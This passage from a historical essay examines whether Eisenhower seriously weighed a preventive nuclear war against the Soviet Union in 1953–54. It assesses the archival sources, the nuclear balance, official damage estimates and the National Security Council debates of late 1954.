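In one of the earlier invented examples, a strike caused losses of 50 units and removed only 30 units of expected loss from a later war, so waiting was better. Suppose that losing free government would be as bad as the later war, at 100 units, and that a strike would cut the chance of it by 30 percentage points. The strike would then remove 60 units of expected loss in total and become worthwhile. But a nuclear war might itself bring emergency rule at home and a long occupation abroad. If dictatorship is as likely with a strike as without one, the danger of dictatorship adds nothing to the case for war, and if a strike makes it more likely, it counts against war. Eisenhower left that possibility out of the passage, though he later asked what anyone would do with the world after such a victory.

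The fourth step needs the most support, and Eisenhower explained it more fully to the Council on 24 September, during a discouraging discussion of North American defence. A new B-52 bomber had easily outrun an American fighter in a recent test, and Radford thought the shortage of trained people was worse than the shortage of money. According to the National Security Council (1953) record, Eisenhower then told the members that they had been avoiding the essential dilemma. He said nobody had found a way to meet the Soviet threat without "ever-greater controls on our economy and on the freedom of our people", and that the country might destroy the way of life it was defending by the methods it used.

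Arthur Flemming, the director of defence mobilisation, was more confident. He thought Congress would agree to extend the two-year term of military service if the government could show a clear need. Eisenhower agreed that Americans would do what was necessary, but he feared they would do it for so long that the American way of life would not survive. So he expected each new control to seem reasonable when the government introduced it, and a free country to become what he called a garrison state, organised permanently for war, without anyone seizing power.

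Sixteen days after the memorandum, Eisenhower came to the same dilemma but did not draw the same conclusion. In the published record of the discussion, he never mentions starting a war. He asked instead for a defence programme the country could sustain for a long time, built on a minimum force that it could expand quickly. This is good evidence that in September he was thinking mainly about the burden of defence, and of war as one possible result of too heavy a burden.

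The fourth step was also open to challenge. Kennan's team in Project Solarium had told Eisenhower in July that the economy could sustain the team's programme for ten years or more. Dulles had a point that dictatorships can take a larger share of national output, but on the official estimates for 1949, the Soviet Union would have had to spend nearly 40 per cent of its output to match 10 per cent of America's. The contest might have exhausted the Soviet Union first. Eisenhower also left out a third outcome, in which the contest continues at a bearable cost and the country stays free. His New Look aimed for that outcome, and he approved the policy paper behind it the following month.

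Silverstone presents war as Eisenhower's alternative to the relaxation that Dulles wanted, but this reads too much into a conditional sentence. Eisenhower wrote that the country would have to consider war "in such circumstances", meaning a contest without end. An agreement with Moscow would have ended the contest, and Eisenhower was looking into one at the time. On 17 September, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered the President's questions about international control of nuclear material as well as the Soviet test, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

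Still, this is the best of the three sources. It gives Eisenhower's own words rather than a note-taker's, and he was writing privately to his closest adviser on foreign policy, so he wasn't trying to frighten Moscow or please voters. He could have made his point about cost without mentioning starting a war. Silverstone also rightly notes that Eisenhower presented the case for war as a moral duty, whereas Truman and his officials had used moral language to reject it. But Eisenhower wrote the memorandum as a comment on a colleague's paper. He gave no orders in it and said only that the government would be forced to consider the question.

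### Churchill's report from Bermuda

Eisenhower, Churchill and the French premier met in Bermuda from 4 to 8 December 1953. Churchill later recalled telling Eisenhower that anyone could say the Russians were evil-minded and meant to destroy the free countries. If their two governments really believed that, he said, perhaps they should act before the Soviets had as many atomic bombs as the United States. According to Churchill, Eisenhower answered that "it ought to be considered".

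Churchill was probably arguing for talks rather than war. He had wanted a summit with the Soviet leaders for months, and the International Churchill Society describes his struggle for one against American and British resistance, in poor health after a severe stroke that June. His remark makes most sense as an attempt to show that the hard line led to an absurd conclusion. If the Russians were as bad as people said, the logical course was to attack them, and since nobody wanted to do that, it was worth trying to talk. Eisenhower's reply may have meant that he was willing to think about an attack, or that he accepted the logic of the "if" and saw no need to argue. We can't tell which from five words reported by the man on the other side of the argument.

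The words themselves are also uncertain. They appear to have reached print through the published diary of Lord Moran, Churchill's doctor. If so, Moran was reporting Churchill's account of what Eisenhower said. Wellcome Collection's *Lord Moran (Charles McMoran Wilson) (1882-1977)*, the catalogue of his papers, lists jottings on the backs of envelopes, some of which went into the book "more or less modified", and letters to his family that he drew on for the years after the war. According to the International Churchill Society (2008), Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert once asked the archive to confirm a date and learned that the entry did not exist, although there is one in the published diary. Another historian quoted in the same source thought that Churchill liked to try out half-formed ideas on his companions, and that Moran mistook some of them for settled fact.

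Other accounts of the conference do not confirm the exchange. Strauss wrote a memorandum on a private meeting about atomic weapons that he attended on 5 December with Eisenhower, Churchill and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. The summary in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation* covers the sharing of nuclear secrets and what to do if the communists renewed the war in Korea, but does not mention striking the Soviet Union first. Dulles (1953), in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State*, noted that Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared the Americans might do something "morally repellant to most of the world". They wanted time for public opinion to form before anyone answered a local attack with atomic weapons. The worry in both conversations was that a war someone else had started would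 become nuclear.

The lack of confirmation doesn't prove that Churchill or Moran invented the remark. Leaders sometimes talk without a note-taker present, and the official record of Bermuda has gaps. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that no American record could be found for a meeting of the three foreign ministers, and refers readers to Moran's book.

Eisenhower's attitude to using atomic weapons is better documented. He told Churchill that they were coming to be regarded as part of conventional armament. Churchill was shocked when he said that the bomb was only a bigger weapon, according to the Hillsdale College Churchill Project's *Atomic Special Relationship*. Eisenhower had held this view for some time. Chernus's *Candor And Korea* quotes a Council meeting of March 1953 at which he and Dulles agreed that the taboos around the use of atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed".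 This makes it more believable that he could discuss a first strike calmly. But being willing to use the bomb in a war doesn't imply a wish to start one, and his plans for Korea depended on the communists attacking again.

Churchill also saw a draft of Eisenhower's upcoming United Nations speech on the peaceful use of atomic energy, later known as "Atoms for Peace". In a note of 6 December, Churchill praised it as helping towards the "easement" he hoped for. So within a few days Eisenhower may have told Churchill that attacking first ought to be considered, and he certainly went to New York to offer the Soviet Union a small step in nuclear cooperation. On New Year's Eve, Eisenhower told an adviser to start following up the offer.

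### The Council meeting of June 1954

The third statement came on 24 June 1954, when the Council was working on NSC 5422 (National Security Council, 1954), a study meant to guide security programmes for the 1956 fiscal year. The day before, the Joint Chiefs had sent Wilson their advice against negotiating, repeating their view that any disarmament agreement Moscow might accept would seriously harm American security (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1954).

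During the meeting, Dulles warned that the allies might not tolerate a tougher policy towards the Soviets for long. Eisenhower replied that this might again raise the "very grave question" of whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union". He added that he had raised it more than once at earlier meetings, and never as a joke.

The point about allies explains why Eisenhower asked the question when he did. If agreements were worthless, as the Chiefs believed, the country had to rely on strength. Much of that strength depended on allies and their bases, and Dulles was now saying that the allies would not stay with a hard policy. The American position would therefore get worse even if the United States kept building weapons. By asking the question, Eisenhower made the members see that anyone who accepted all of this had a reason to fight soon, unless they gave up one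 of the assumptions.

The phrase "get ready to fight" is ambiguous. Silverstone and Trachtenberg think it refers to preventive war, and the word "now" supports their reading. But in a discussion of future defence programmes, it could also mean preparing for a war that the Soviets might start. Eisenhower's insistence that he was not being facetious favours the first reading, since he would hardly have needed to say so about ordinary defence preparations.

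The record is stronger evidence than Churchill's report but slightly weaker than the memorandum. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy* lists it among the records in Eisenhower's papers. Council staff wrote these accounts as summaries in indirect speech for use inside the government, so "facetiously" may be the note-taker's word. But they wrote soon after the event. S. Everett Gleason, the Council's deputy executive secretary, regularly drafted the accounts, and a footnote to Gleason (1953) dates one draft to 11 December, three days after the Bermuda conference it mentions. He had no obvious reason to make the President sound more warlike than he was, and he kept the remark in when he might have been expected to soften it.

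The record of the previous day's meeting, which Gleason signed, shows that Eisenhower was thinking about abolishing atomic weapons that week. Dulles had recommended against a moratorium on nuclear tests, partly because he assumed the United States would oppose abolishing atomic weapons except as part of general disarmament. Eisenhower accepted the recommendation but strongly challenged the assumption. If anyone found a way to make certain that atomic weapons were abolished, he said, he would be "the very first to endorse it", whatever happened to other arms (National Security Council, 1954). He had no such method to offer, and said that testing would continue.

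Eisenhower gave a military reason. He said the United States, with its great resources, could beat the Soviet Union in any kind of war except an atomic one, where surprise seemed almost decisive. He also said that, for the first time in its history, the country was frightened by the prospect of war. He asked Radford whether Soviet bombers would come in formation or singly, and asked Strauss how high a defensive weapon would have to explode to spare the city below. He dismissed the morality of using atomic weapons as irrelevant to the question.

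On consecutive days, Eisenhower wanted to get rid of atomic weapons and asked whether it was time to prepare for war. Both responses came from the fear that a surprise attack could defeat the United States, even though it would win any long war. The country would be safer if neither side had atomic weapons, but if abolition was impossible, there was a case for fighting before the Soviet Union had enough of them. Eisenhower would have preferred abolition and was not eager for war, but he had a serious reason to consider it.

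### Was he in earnest?

Eisenhower was not bluffing Moscow, because these statements were meant to stay secret. The remaining explanations are that he was tempted by war, was testing his advisers, or was worried about the cost of defence.

The clearest evidence that Eisenhower was tempted by preventive war would be orders to prepare for it. A President moving towards war would at some point have asked for a date, a plan for winning over the allies or doing without them, and a way to handle Congress. None of the three documents contains such a request. This doesn't prove that he wasn't tempted, because SAC already had bombers and war plans, and he could have kept the option open without telling anyone to prepare it. But when he followed up these conversations, he asked about arms control, approved a defence policy meant to last for decades and pursued his proposal for peaceful atomic energy.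 His public language also fitted a long contest better than an early war. Although NSC 68 had named a year of danger, he said in a broadcast of May 1953, which Chernus quotes, that the danger could not be "fixed or confined to one specific instant", and he called the period "an age of peril".

The settings suggest that Eisenhower was testing other people's arguments. Each time he raised the question, he was answering someone whose premises led towards war if nothing else changed. Dulles had written that the country could not keep up the contest, Churchill had set out the logic of attack, and in June Dulles doubted that the allies would last. If Eisenhower had been set on war, he would probably have brought it up unprompted at least once. He said he had also raised the question at other Council meetings, so records of those could change this interpretation.

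Eisenhower's denial that he was being facetious is weaker evidence against this reading than it might seem, because a president can be entirely serious when he asks his advisers whether they are prepared to accept the consequences of their position. A private note arguing for war, written with no adviser to instruct, would be stronger evidence against it. The September memorandum comes closest, but Eisenhower addressed it to Dulles, in answer to Dulles's paper.

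Worry about cost is a very good explanation for why Eisenhower raised the question in September, but a rather poor one for June. Cost was the premise of the September memorandum and dominated his remarks to the Council two weeks later. The Claremont Review of Books' *A New Look at the New Look* likewise describes his fear that unchecked defence spending would produce a garrison state. In June, however, he was prompted by a point about allies rather than by money, although the Council had a paper on future programmes in front of it.

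People who think Eisenhower could have meant it can also point to his private remarks in later years. History News Network quotes him telling the British ambassador that he would "rather be atomized than communized", and telling congressional leaders that he might be the last person alive but would not surrender. He said these things in his second term, about what he would do if war had already broken out or if he had to choose between war and submission. They show that he could face the prospect of nuclear war, which is some reason to think his earlier questions were sincere, but they don't show whether he would have started one.

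Trachtenberg is right that preventive war was a live question for Eisenhower between September 1953 and June 1954. Eisenhower wrote the argument down himself, returned to it in front of his most senior advisers, and told them he meant it. Silverstone's phrase "active consideration" is fair if it means that Eisenhower thought the argument through and would not dismiss it, but too strong if it suggests that he was preparing to act. The documents best fit a President who thought his advisers' assumptions really might lead to war and hoped that one of those assumptions was wrong. In August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war was an impossibility.

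## What would a first strike have achieved, and at what cost?

By 1954 the United States could have destroyed most large Soviet cities within a few hours of its bombers reaching the Soviet frontier. American planners were far less confident of destroying every Soviet bomb. A few dozen surviving bombs could have killed millions of Americans, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe even if none survived. Eisenhower also objected that, even if the strike went perfectly, he did not know what the United States would do with its victory.

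### The balance from 1950 to 1956

The US government has since declassified its yearly stockpile totals. Its estimates of the Soviet stockpile appear in several documents. NSC 68 forecast the stockpile's size in 1950. The National Security Council's *Summary Evaluation of the Net Capability of the USSR* (NSC 140/1), prepared by a committee under the retired Air Force general Idwal Edwards, gives figures for 1953 and 1955. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954) gives the intelligence agencies' estimates for later years. For the American bomber force, *The Strategic Air Command*, LeMay's 1954 lecture at the National War College, gives the number of aircraft under his command in each year up to then.

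| Year | American warheads | SAC's strength | Soviet warheads, by American estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 850 aircraft | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 950 aircraft | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1,225 aircraft | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,744 aircraft | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | about 2,005 aircraft | 353 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 25 bomber wings ready | 300–534 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 35 bomber wings planned | 754 |

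The aircraft totals include tankers, fighters and reconnaissance planes. A Strategic Air Command (1950) briefing listed 512 bombers in April 1950, only half of which could carry atomic bombs. By January 1954, LeMay had 835 bombers, about 750 of which could carry atomic bombs. The B-36s could reach any Soviet target from North America or Guam, but the newer B-47 jets needed tankers or overseas bases. The U.S. Air Force (1955) reported that 15 B-47 wings and ten B-36 wings were ready in March 1955, or roughly 975 aircraft at full strength.

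The Soviet long-range force consisted of about 1,000 Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29. A Tu-4 with most of its guns removed could reach any American target, but only on a one-way flight. Edwards's committee thought that by mid-1955 the Soviets might also have up to 180 heavy bombers able to make the round trip.

Between 1953 and 1956, the American lead in warheads grew from about 1,050 to about 2,900, while the ratio fell from about ten to one to about five to one. American officials worried less about either measure than about the approach of "atomic plenty," when the Soviet Union would have enough weapons to devastate the United States even though it had fewer.

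### What American intelligence did not know

The figures for Soviet weapons were rough guesses. According to the CIA estimate, by early 1954 American intelligence had detected seven Soviet nuclear explosions and had some idea of how much bomb material the Soviets were producing, but did not know what kinds of weapon they would make from it. The analysts calculated that the material available by mid-1957 could make either 1,015 weapons of mixed sizes or 2,400 small ones. They added that the true figures might be half or twice their estimates.

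The analysts knew even less about new Soviet bombers. They had seen one unfamiliar large aircraft at a Moscow air show in 1951. In 1953 observers saw several aircraft on the ground with tails about five feet taller than a Tu-4's. From this and a few other sightings, the analysts projected that the Soviets would have 500 turboprop heavy bombers by the end of 1957. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten jet bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that the Soviets might have 40. The display led to several years of inflated estimates and a scare about a "bomber gap".

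Overestimating the Soviet force made both striking and waiting look worse, because it raised the damage expected from retaliation now and from a later war. SAC could not destroy bombs and bombers it could not find, so ignorance of their locations weakened only the case for striking.

LeMay called American intelligence on these questions "pretty sorry". For one exercise, SAC gave its crews 17-year-old information about a target in Missouri because its information on some Soviet targets was that old. LeMay recalled that the Americans had known much more about Japan than they now knew about Russia, yet they found twice as many targets there as they had known about once they began photographing it from the air. He expected the same to happen over Russia, but those photographs would come only after the war had started.

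### The two-hour attack

On 15 March 1954, SAC briefed officers from all the services on its war plan at its headquarters in Omaha. *A Smoking Radiating Ruin at the End of Two Hours* (Moore, 1954), a memorandum by a Navy captain who was there, takes its title from his final impression of what would happen to Russia. In the best conditions, SAC expected to drop 600 to 750 bombs. LeMay had explained how such an attack would work in his lecture seven weeks earlier.

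The bombers would enter Soviet radar cover from many directions at once. Medium bombers from Britain would attack north-western Russia. Others, from Britain and Morocco, would approach the south-west along the Mediterranean and withdraw to North Africa. B-36s would come from North America, and aircraft from Alaska and Guam would strike the Soviet Far East and the region around Lake Baikal. Each group would bomb the outlying targets first and carry on inland, and the last bombs would fall about two hours after the first aircraft appeared on Soviet radar. The defenders would have no time to move fighters between regions, and few fighters could land, refuel and take off again. SAC had earlier expected to need about 30 days to attack 70 target areas, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Harmon Report* (1949).

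However, the two hours did not include the preparations. The first squadrons would leave for their forward bases 12 to 24 hours after the order, and a smaller attack, mainly by B-36s, would take about 60 hours. The Atomic Energy Commission still owned the bombs, so SAC had to collect them first. Edwards's committee estimated that SAC needed three to six days before its first strikes. A government that chose its own date could start preparing early, but it would have to move hundreds of bombers across the world without alarming Moscow.

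The United States would also have needed its allies, because the full attack depended on bases in Britain and Morocco. LeMay had alternative plans in case politics ruled out allied bases, including one in which bombers took off from the United States and refuelled on the way, but the attack would have been lighter. An American president who wanted the strongest possible blow would therefore have had to either tell the allies or put their territory at risk without telling them.

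The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), which analysed war plans for the Joint Chiefs, studied the combined atomic attacks that all American commands planned for July 1955. In its *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*, an officer told Radford to expect 77 million casualties in the Soviet bloc, including 60 million dead. The attacks would hit 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill 75 to 84 per cent of the people in them. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the war plan of the late 1940s, with 133 bombs, had projected 2.7 million deaths.

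The group had orders not to assess whether the bombers would reach their targets. It assumed that every American weapon reached its release point and called this the most unrealistic assumption in the study.

### What the Soviets would have had left

The 1955 plan covered 645 airfields in the Soviet bloc but left out about 320 emergency strips. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group allowed for radioactive fallout on some of these strips and concluded that at least 240 would still be usable. It estimated that the Soviets had 284 atomic weapons, though the number could have been anywhere from 190 to 426, and about 5,100 medium and light bombers that could carry them. Even if only 5 per cent of the aircraft survived, which the group thought improbably few, they could carry 75 weapons to the United States and, in a single strike, 85 per cent of the rest, about 178, to American overseas bases and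 allied countries.

The group doubted that the attack would disarm the Soviet Union, partly because the Soviets would probably have launched their own bombers first. The best military argument for a preventive strike was that it would remove this problem. But it would still miss the airfields and storage sites that the Americans had failed to locate, and a Soviet commander would need only a few of them to retaliate.

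LeMay thought he could eventually solve the airfield problem by bombing all 600 or so Soviet airfields in the first attack. He expected the United States to have enough weapons for such an attack long before the Soviets could do the same to American bases. So the earliest date for a strike was not obviously the best. In mid-1953 the Soviets had fewer bombs, but SAC had only 23 wings ready for operations, as Radford told the National Security Council (1953) that September. Only four of those wings flew B-47s. Two years later SAC could hit far more airfields, but each Soviet bomb it missed was likely to be more powerful.

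### What a Soviet attack would have done to the United States

The official damage estimates assumed that the Soviets attacked first, by surprise, with nearly everything they had. For any given year, the estimates are therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage the Soviets could have done in retaliation for an American first strike.

The Office of the Historian's *Net Capability of the USSR to Injure the Continental US*, an estimate for mid-1952, predicted serious but not permanently crippling damage. The next estimate, NSC 140/1, by Edwards's committee, was much more detailed. It assumed that the Soviets would have 120 bombs in mid-1953, each equal to about 80,000 tons of TNT, and would send 62 against 31 cities and industrial centres and most of the rest against American bomber bases. It estimated that 47 bombs would reach the cities after breakdowns, navigation errors and losses to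 American defences, which would shoot down only about 7 per cent of the attacking bombers.

The committee put casualties at up to 9 million, half of them deaths, but said the real number might be half that. Industry in the affected areas, which accounted for a third of national production, would stop at first, though most plants would survive. For mid-1955, with 300 Soviet bombs, it estimated up to 12.5 million casualties and a halt to two-thirds of production. If the Soviets attacked without warning and aimed only to kill people, ignoring the bomber bases, casualties could reach 24 million in 1953 and 31 million in 1955. In the main case, the United States would still have been able to retaliate and, in the committee's opinion, win the war.

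These numbers were soon out of date. The committee assumed that the Soviets would have no thermonuclear weapon they could deliver before mid-1955. The Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and by February 1954 the CIA thought they could already make bombs with the force of a million tons of TNT, more than twelve times as powerful as those in the committee's calculation.

In August 1955 Eisenhower reminded the National Security Council that he wanted these evaluations to cover the damage to both countries (National Security Council, 1955). He described the results of the next one in his diary (Eisenhower, 1956, *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*). It covered two versions of a war in 1958. In the first, the United States had no warning until Soviet bombers reached the northern radar line. In the second, it had a month's general warning but no exact date. In the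 first version, the American economy collapsed almost completely and did not begin to work again for six months to a year, and the federal government was wiped out. Eisenhower did not record a death toll, but he noted that about 65 per cent of the population would need medical care and most would not get it. The Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage. The month's warning made no significant difference to American losses.

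The 1957 evaluation covered a hypothetical Soviet attack in mid-1960. The officers who briefed the National Security Council compared surprise attacks with attacks on fully alerted American forces, and attacks on military targets alone with attacks on a mixture of targets. They assumed that some Soviet bombers would fly one-way missions and that some submarines would carry guided missiles. They concluded that the survival of the United States would be in doubt in every case. By then, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, were warning that the new Soviet bombers and missiles might destroy SAC.

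In five years, the official view of what a war could do to the United States went from serious damage to possible national destruction. The Air Force staff study and the Advance Study Group were right that the window for a first strike was closing.

### Western Europe

A strike that protected American cities could still have been a disaster for the allies, because Soviet light bombers that could not reach Chicago could reach much of Western Europe. According to the figures for 1955, the Soviets could have sent more than twice as many surviving weapons against allied countries and overseas bases as against the United States.

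The Soviet army would also have been largely intact. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that it could break through the main allied line in Central Europe within one or two months, even though the plan set aside about 135 atomic weapons to use against Soviet troops there. Destroying Soviet industry would not stop the army quickly, because it could fight for four to seven months on existing supplies. After that it would run short of fuel, unless it captured West Germany's refineries and stocks, which held enough for a year of operations in Europe. The group could find no allied plan to destroy those refineries and stocks.

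About 100 more atomic weapons might have given the allies a fair chance of holding on for five or six months, if they controlled the air and the Soviets did not use atomic bombs on allied troops. But these weapons would have gone off in or near the countries the Americans were defending. LeMay was more optimistic than the group because he thought Soviet commanders would become cautious as soon as they realised no more supplies were coming. Even if he was right, the West Germans would have had to live through the weeks before the Soviet advance slowed.

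### Putting the figures into the formula

Striking causes less expected harm than waiting when C-now, the harm from the strike, is smaller than (*p* − *r*) × C-later, the amount by which the strike reduces the expected harm from a later war. We can apply this to the official figures, using deaths as the measure of harm, but we have to invent several of the numbers.

After a first strike in 1955, the Soviet Union could still have launched 75 weapons at the United States. NSC 140/1 estimated that about 60 per cent of the bombs sent against cities that year would arrive, and that each would kill at most about 69,000 people. At those rates, 45 bombs would arrive and kill about 3 million Americans. If the same share of the smaller Soviet stockpile had survived a strike in 1953, about 2 million would have died. The figure for 1957 is an assumed 20 million, because the Soviet Union would have had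 far more bombs by then, many of them thermonuclear.

Suppose also that a later war, fought around 1960, would kill 50 million Americans, 20 million Western Europeans and 100 million people in the Soviet bloc. American planners estimated that a strike in 1955 would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc. It would also kill perhaps 10 million Western Europeans. The last column shows how much a strike would have to reduce the chance of a later war to save lives overall.

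| Year of strike | Whose deaths count | Deaths from the strike | Deaths in a later war | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Americans | 2 million | 50 million | 4 points |
| 1955 | Americans | 3 million | 50 million | 6 points |
| 1957 | Americans | 20 million | 50 million | 40 points |
| 1955 | Americans and Western Europeans | 13 million | 70 million | 19 points |
| 1955 | Everyone | 73 million | 170 million | 43 points |

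If the chance of a later war was 10 per cent, a strike could reduce it by at most 10 points, which could justify striking only in the first two cases. If the chance was 50 per cent and a strike would cut it to 20, the reduction of 30 points would also justify a strike in 1955 for someone who counted only Americans and Western Europeans, but not for someone who counted everyone. If a later war was otherwise certain and a strike would cut the chance to 10 per cent, striking would be justified in all five cases.

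These results suggest that the military facts alone did not rule out a preventive war. A planner who counted only American lives could have thought a strike in 1953 or 1955 worthwhile even if a later war was fairly unlikely. The advocates of a strike did the arithmetic competently but left out some costs, mainly the deaths of people in other countries.

But a planner could not rely on the low figures for American deaths. If the Soviets launched their whole force in 1953 and aimed it at people, 12 million Americans might die, and a strike would need to reduce the chance of war by 24 percentage points rather than 4. The figure of 3 million deaths for 1955 is probably too low as well, because it assumes 80-kiloton bombs when some would have been much larger. Other errors make the case for a strike look too weak. By 1961 American planners expected a full attack to kill 285 million people, according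 to the Naval History and Heritage Command. If that number replaces the 100 million in the last case, a strike would need to reduce the chance of war by only 21 points, because the war it might prevent would be worse.

Someone would also have had to keep the survivors from rebuilding, and this part of the problem bothered Eisenhower most.

### What to do with a victory

Eisenhower told the three teams at the Solarium presentations in July 1953 that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, because no individual freedom would survive such a war. He said Americans had shown after earlier wars that they did not want to occupy conquered territory for as long as the job required, and he asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won.

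The Council returned to the question on 25 March 1954, ten days after SAC's briefing in Omaha, when it considered a draft paper on American aims in a general war. General Ridgway and Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, objected that full use of the nuclear arsenal might cause chaos and suffering on a scale Europe had not known since the Thirty Years War of the seventeenth century. They could not see how the United States would cope with such a victory or set up a workable occupation. They wanted planners to judge any attack partly by what it would leave behind, and to start planning for the peace well before a war. Radford replied that detailed plans of that kind were impractical.

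Eisenhower rejected the two officers' advice with some heat (National Security Council, 1954). He said that winning would have to come before everything else, and that nobody could tell what the country would do afterwards. The draft's first aim was a victory that would secure American survival "as a free nation" and preserve free institutions after the war, but he wanted to end the sentence at "victory". He said the government had put up with a coal strike during the Second World War because the country was free, but could never allow one in a war with the Soviet Union.

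He then said he believed every free nation that entered the war would "come out of it as a dictatorship". They would have to give up their freedom to survive. The Council kept the word "survival" in the first aim but cut the references to freedom. It also deleted two paragraphs about preventing new dictatorships in the defeated countries and building a just international order. George Humphrey, the Secretary of the Treasury, had suggested those cuts because the rest of the paper made sense without them.

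Eisenhower was talking about a war that began with a heavy Soviet atomic attack, and he said the United States would enter no other kind. In such a war, a government might accept dictatorship to avoid defeat. A government that started the war would have chosen to risk dictatorship. Ridgway and Carney's objection is therefore stronger against a preventive war than against the war they were discussing.

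In June 1954, the same month he asked the Council whether to get ready to fight, Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers to imagine that they had won, and that everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok lay in ruins, without government or communications and full of starving people. He asked them what they would do with it.

The recovery of Germany and Japan is a weak precedent for what would have followed a first strike, because most of their people had survived, including many of the officials and engineers who ran them. According to LeMay, bombing had destroyed or badly damaged more than 60 cities in each, and within a few years both were functioning countries on good terms with the United States. The plan for 1955 would have killed at least three-quarters of the inhabitants of nearly every major Soviet city, including most of the country's skilled workers and administrators. The occupiers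 would have had to feed and govern the survivors across a territory much larger than the United States.

The United States could have left the ruins alone and bombed any new weapons factory that appeared. This would have been cheaper, but it would have required watching a sixth of the world's land indefinitely, with poor intelligence, and killing more people whenever the survivors seemed to be rebuilding. The survivors' descendants would have had strong reasons to want a bomb. Either way, *r* would have stayed well above zero unless the United States kept up the effort for decades.

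Eisenhower's fear for freedom at home is less convincing if the strike is perfect. With its own cities intact, the United States would not have needed emergency rule to recover. It would still have needed a large conscript army for the occupation, and probably strict secrecy and tight control of dissent about the strike. That is close to the garrison state he feared from a long Cold War. In the September memorandum he treated the danger of dictatorship as a possible reason to start a war, but in July he had said that the war itself would end freedom.

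## Why did the Council refuse to force a showdown in late 1954?

In November 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged the National Security Council to act more boldly against the Soviet bloc while the United States still had its nuclear lead. They wanted the country to accept a greater risk of war, but they did not propose starting one. The Council debated the proposal on 24 November and 21 December and rejected it. Dulles, who made most of the case against it, argued that only action against Russia itself would stop the growth of the Soviet arsenal, and that bolder measures would drive away the United States' allies.

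### What the Chiefs asked for

Eisenhower's policy paper of October 1953, NSC 162/2, called for the United States to create the conditions for a lasting settlement with Moscow before both sides reached atomic plenty. A year later Wilson asked the Chiefs how to do this, and they answered in two memoranda, which Watson quotes. On 3 November they wrote that the non-communist countries had ample resources to meet the Soviet threat and, if they acted in time, a high chance of keeping the peace. If they failed to do so, the United States might be isolated within a few years and have to either give in to Soviet designs or resist them under unfavourable conditions.

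On 12 November the Chiefs added that the existing policy was sound but that the government had applied it too passively. They argued that the United States could not succeed if it deferred to its most cautious allies or refused to run certain risks. Wilson had also asked for specific ways to meet limited aggression and piecemeal conquest. The Chiefs offered none and suggested that the Council assign the task to one of its own agencies.

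Radford made the case in person on 24 November. According to the National Security Council (1954) record of that meeting, he said that once the Soviet Union reached a nuclear balance, the United States could no longer count on fear to keep it from starting a general war, and the Chiefs could no longer guarantee that the United States would win one. He argued that if Soviet aims stayed the same, Moscow would force the issue sooner or later, so time to reach an accommodation was limited. He said he could promise a successful outcome if bolder action led to war before atomic plenty. But if the United States kept reacting to communist moves instead of "forestalling" them, he said, it could expect only a showdown by 1959 or 1960.

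Radford was promising victory, but even in a war that the United States won, the Soviets could have bombed American cities and invaded Western Europe.

Cutler summed up the Chiefs' position as a call to take greater risks of war without trying to provoke one. Radford had just described Soviet policy since 1945 in almost the same words and called it very successful, so in effect he wanted the United States to copy it. This was a milder proposal than the Advance Study Group's because it accepted a risk of war but did not aim to start one. But the Chiefs' hurry came from the same "better now than later" reasoning as preventive war. They were willing to run a risk in 1955 that they would not want to run in 1960.

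### Where and how?

Eisenhower wanted to know what the Chiefs would actually do. He said critics of the current policy should pick specific upcoming problems and decide how they would handle each one. When Cutler asked Radford for examples, Radford replied that the Chiefs could not suggest specific actions, because these would have to include diplomacy, economic measures and propaganda as well as military action.

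Eisenhower asked with some impatience where and how the United States was to become more dynamic, and said repeatedly that he could find no basic disagreement among his advisers. Allen Dulles accepted Radford's forecast that the Soviets would be relatively stronger in five years, but thought policy needed only a "more aggressive tone". Eisenhower eventually said he was tired of abstractions and that they got him down.

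Secretary of State Dulles tried to supply the missing proposal himself, asking whether the military really wanted to tell the Soviets to restore freedom to Czechoslovakia by a certain date "or else". Radford neither confirmed nor denied it. He described a recent talk with the French general Guillaume, who was moving troops from Indochina to North Africa and expected the next great conflict with communism there. When Dulles asked what the military would do about North Africa, Radford said they would back the Arabs outright against the French.

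Dulles asked sharply whether that was a political decision, and so a matter for the State Department. He also said France would respond by refusing to ratify the agreements on rearming West Germany, which the Chiefs badly wanted. Radford said he had raised North Africa only because Cutler had pressed him for an example of the United States deferring to its most timid allies.

The Council criticised Radford for naming no actions, yet Dulles rebuked him when he named one. Radford had more material available than he used. Task Force C had written a detailed programme of pressure in 1953, and he had heard Sleeper's briefing on Project Control and liked it. But the Council had already declined to adopt the Task Force C programme, and Project Control ended in atomic attacks. A list of specific actions would have made it much harder to describe the Chiefs' position as well short of war.

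Eisenhower also twice challenged Radford's forecast of a Soviet attack. If American policy was as futile as Radford claimed, he said, the Soviet Union could get what it wanted without going to war. This counts against the prediction of an attack, but it does not address another danger described in the memorandum of 3 November, that an isolated United States would give way step by step to a stronger rival. It may even make that danger seem more likely.

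### Dulles's argument against half measures

Dulles did not think the government had been timid. On 24 November he listed the risks it had already taken. American aircraft had flown over Soviet territory and shot down Chinese planes near Hainan, and the United States was about to sign a defence treaty with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan. It had also done much to bring about the decision to rearm West Germany. He added sarcastically that he was not sure staying out of war had been a bad thing.

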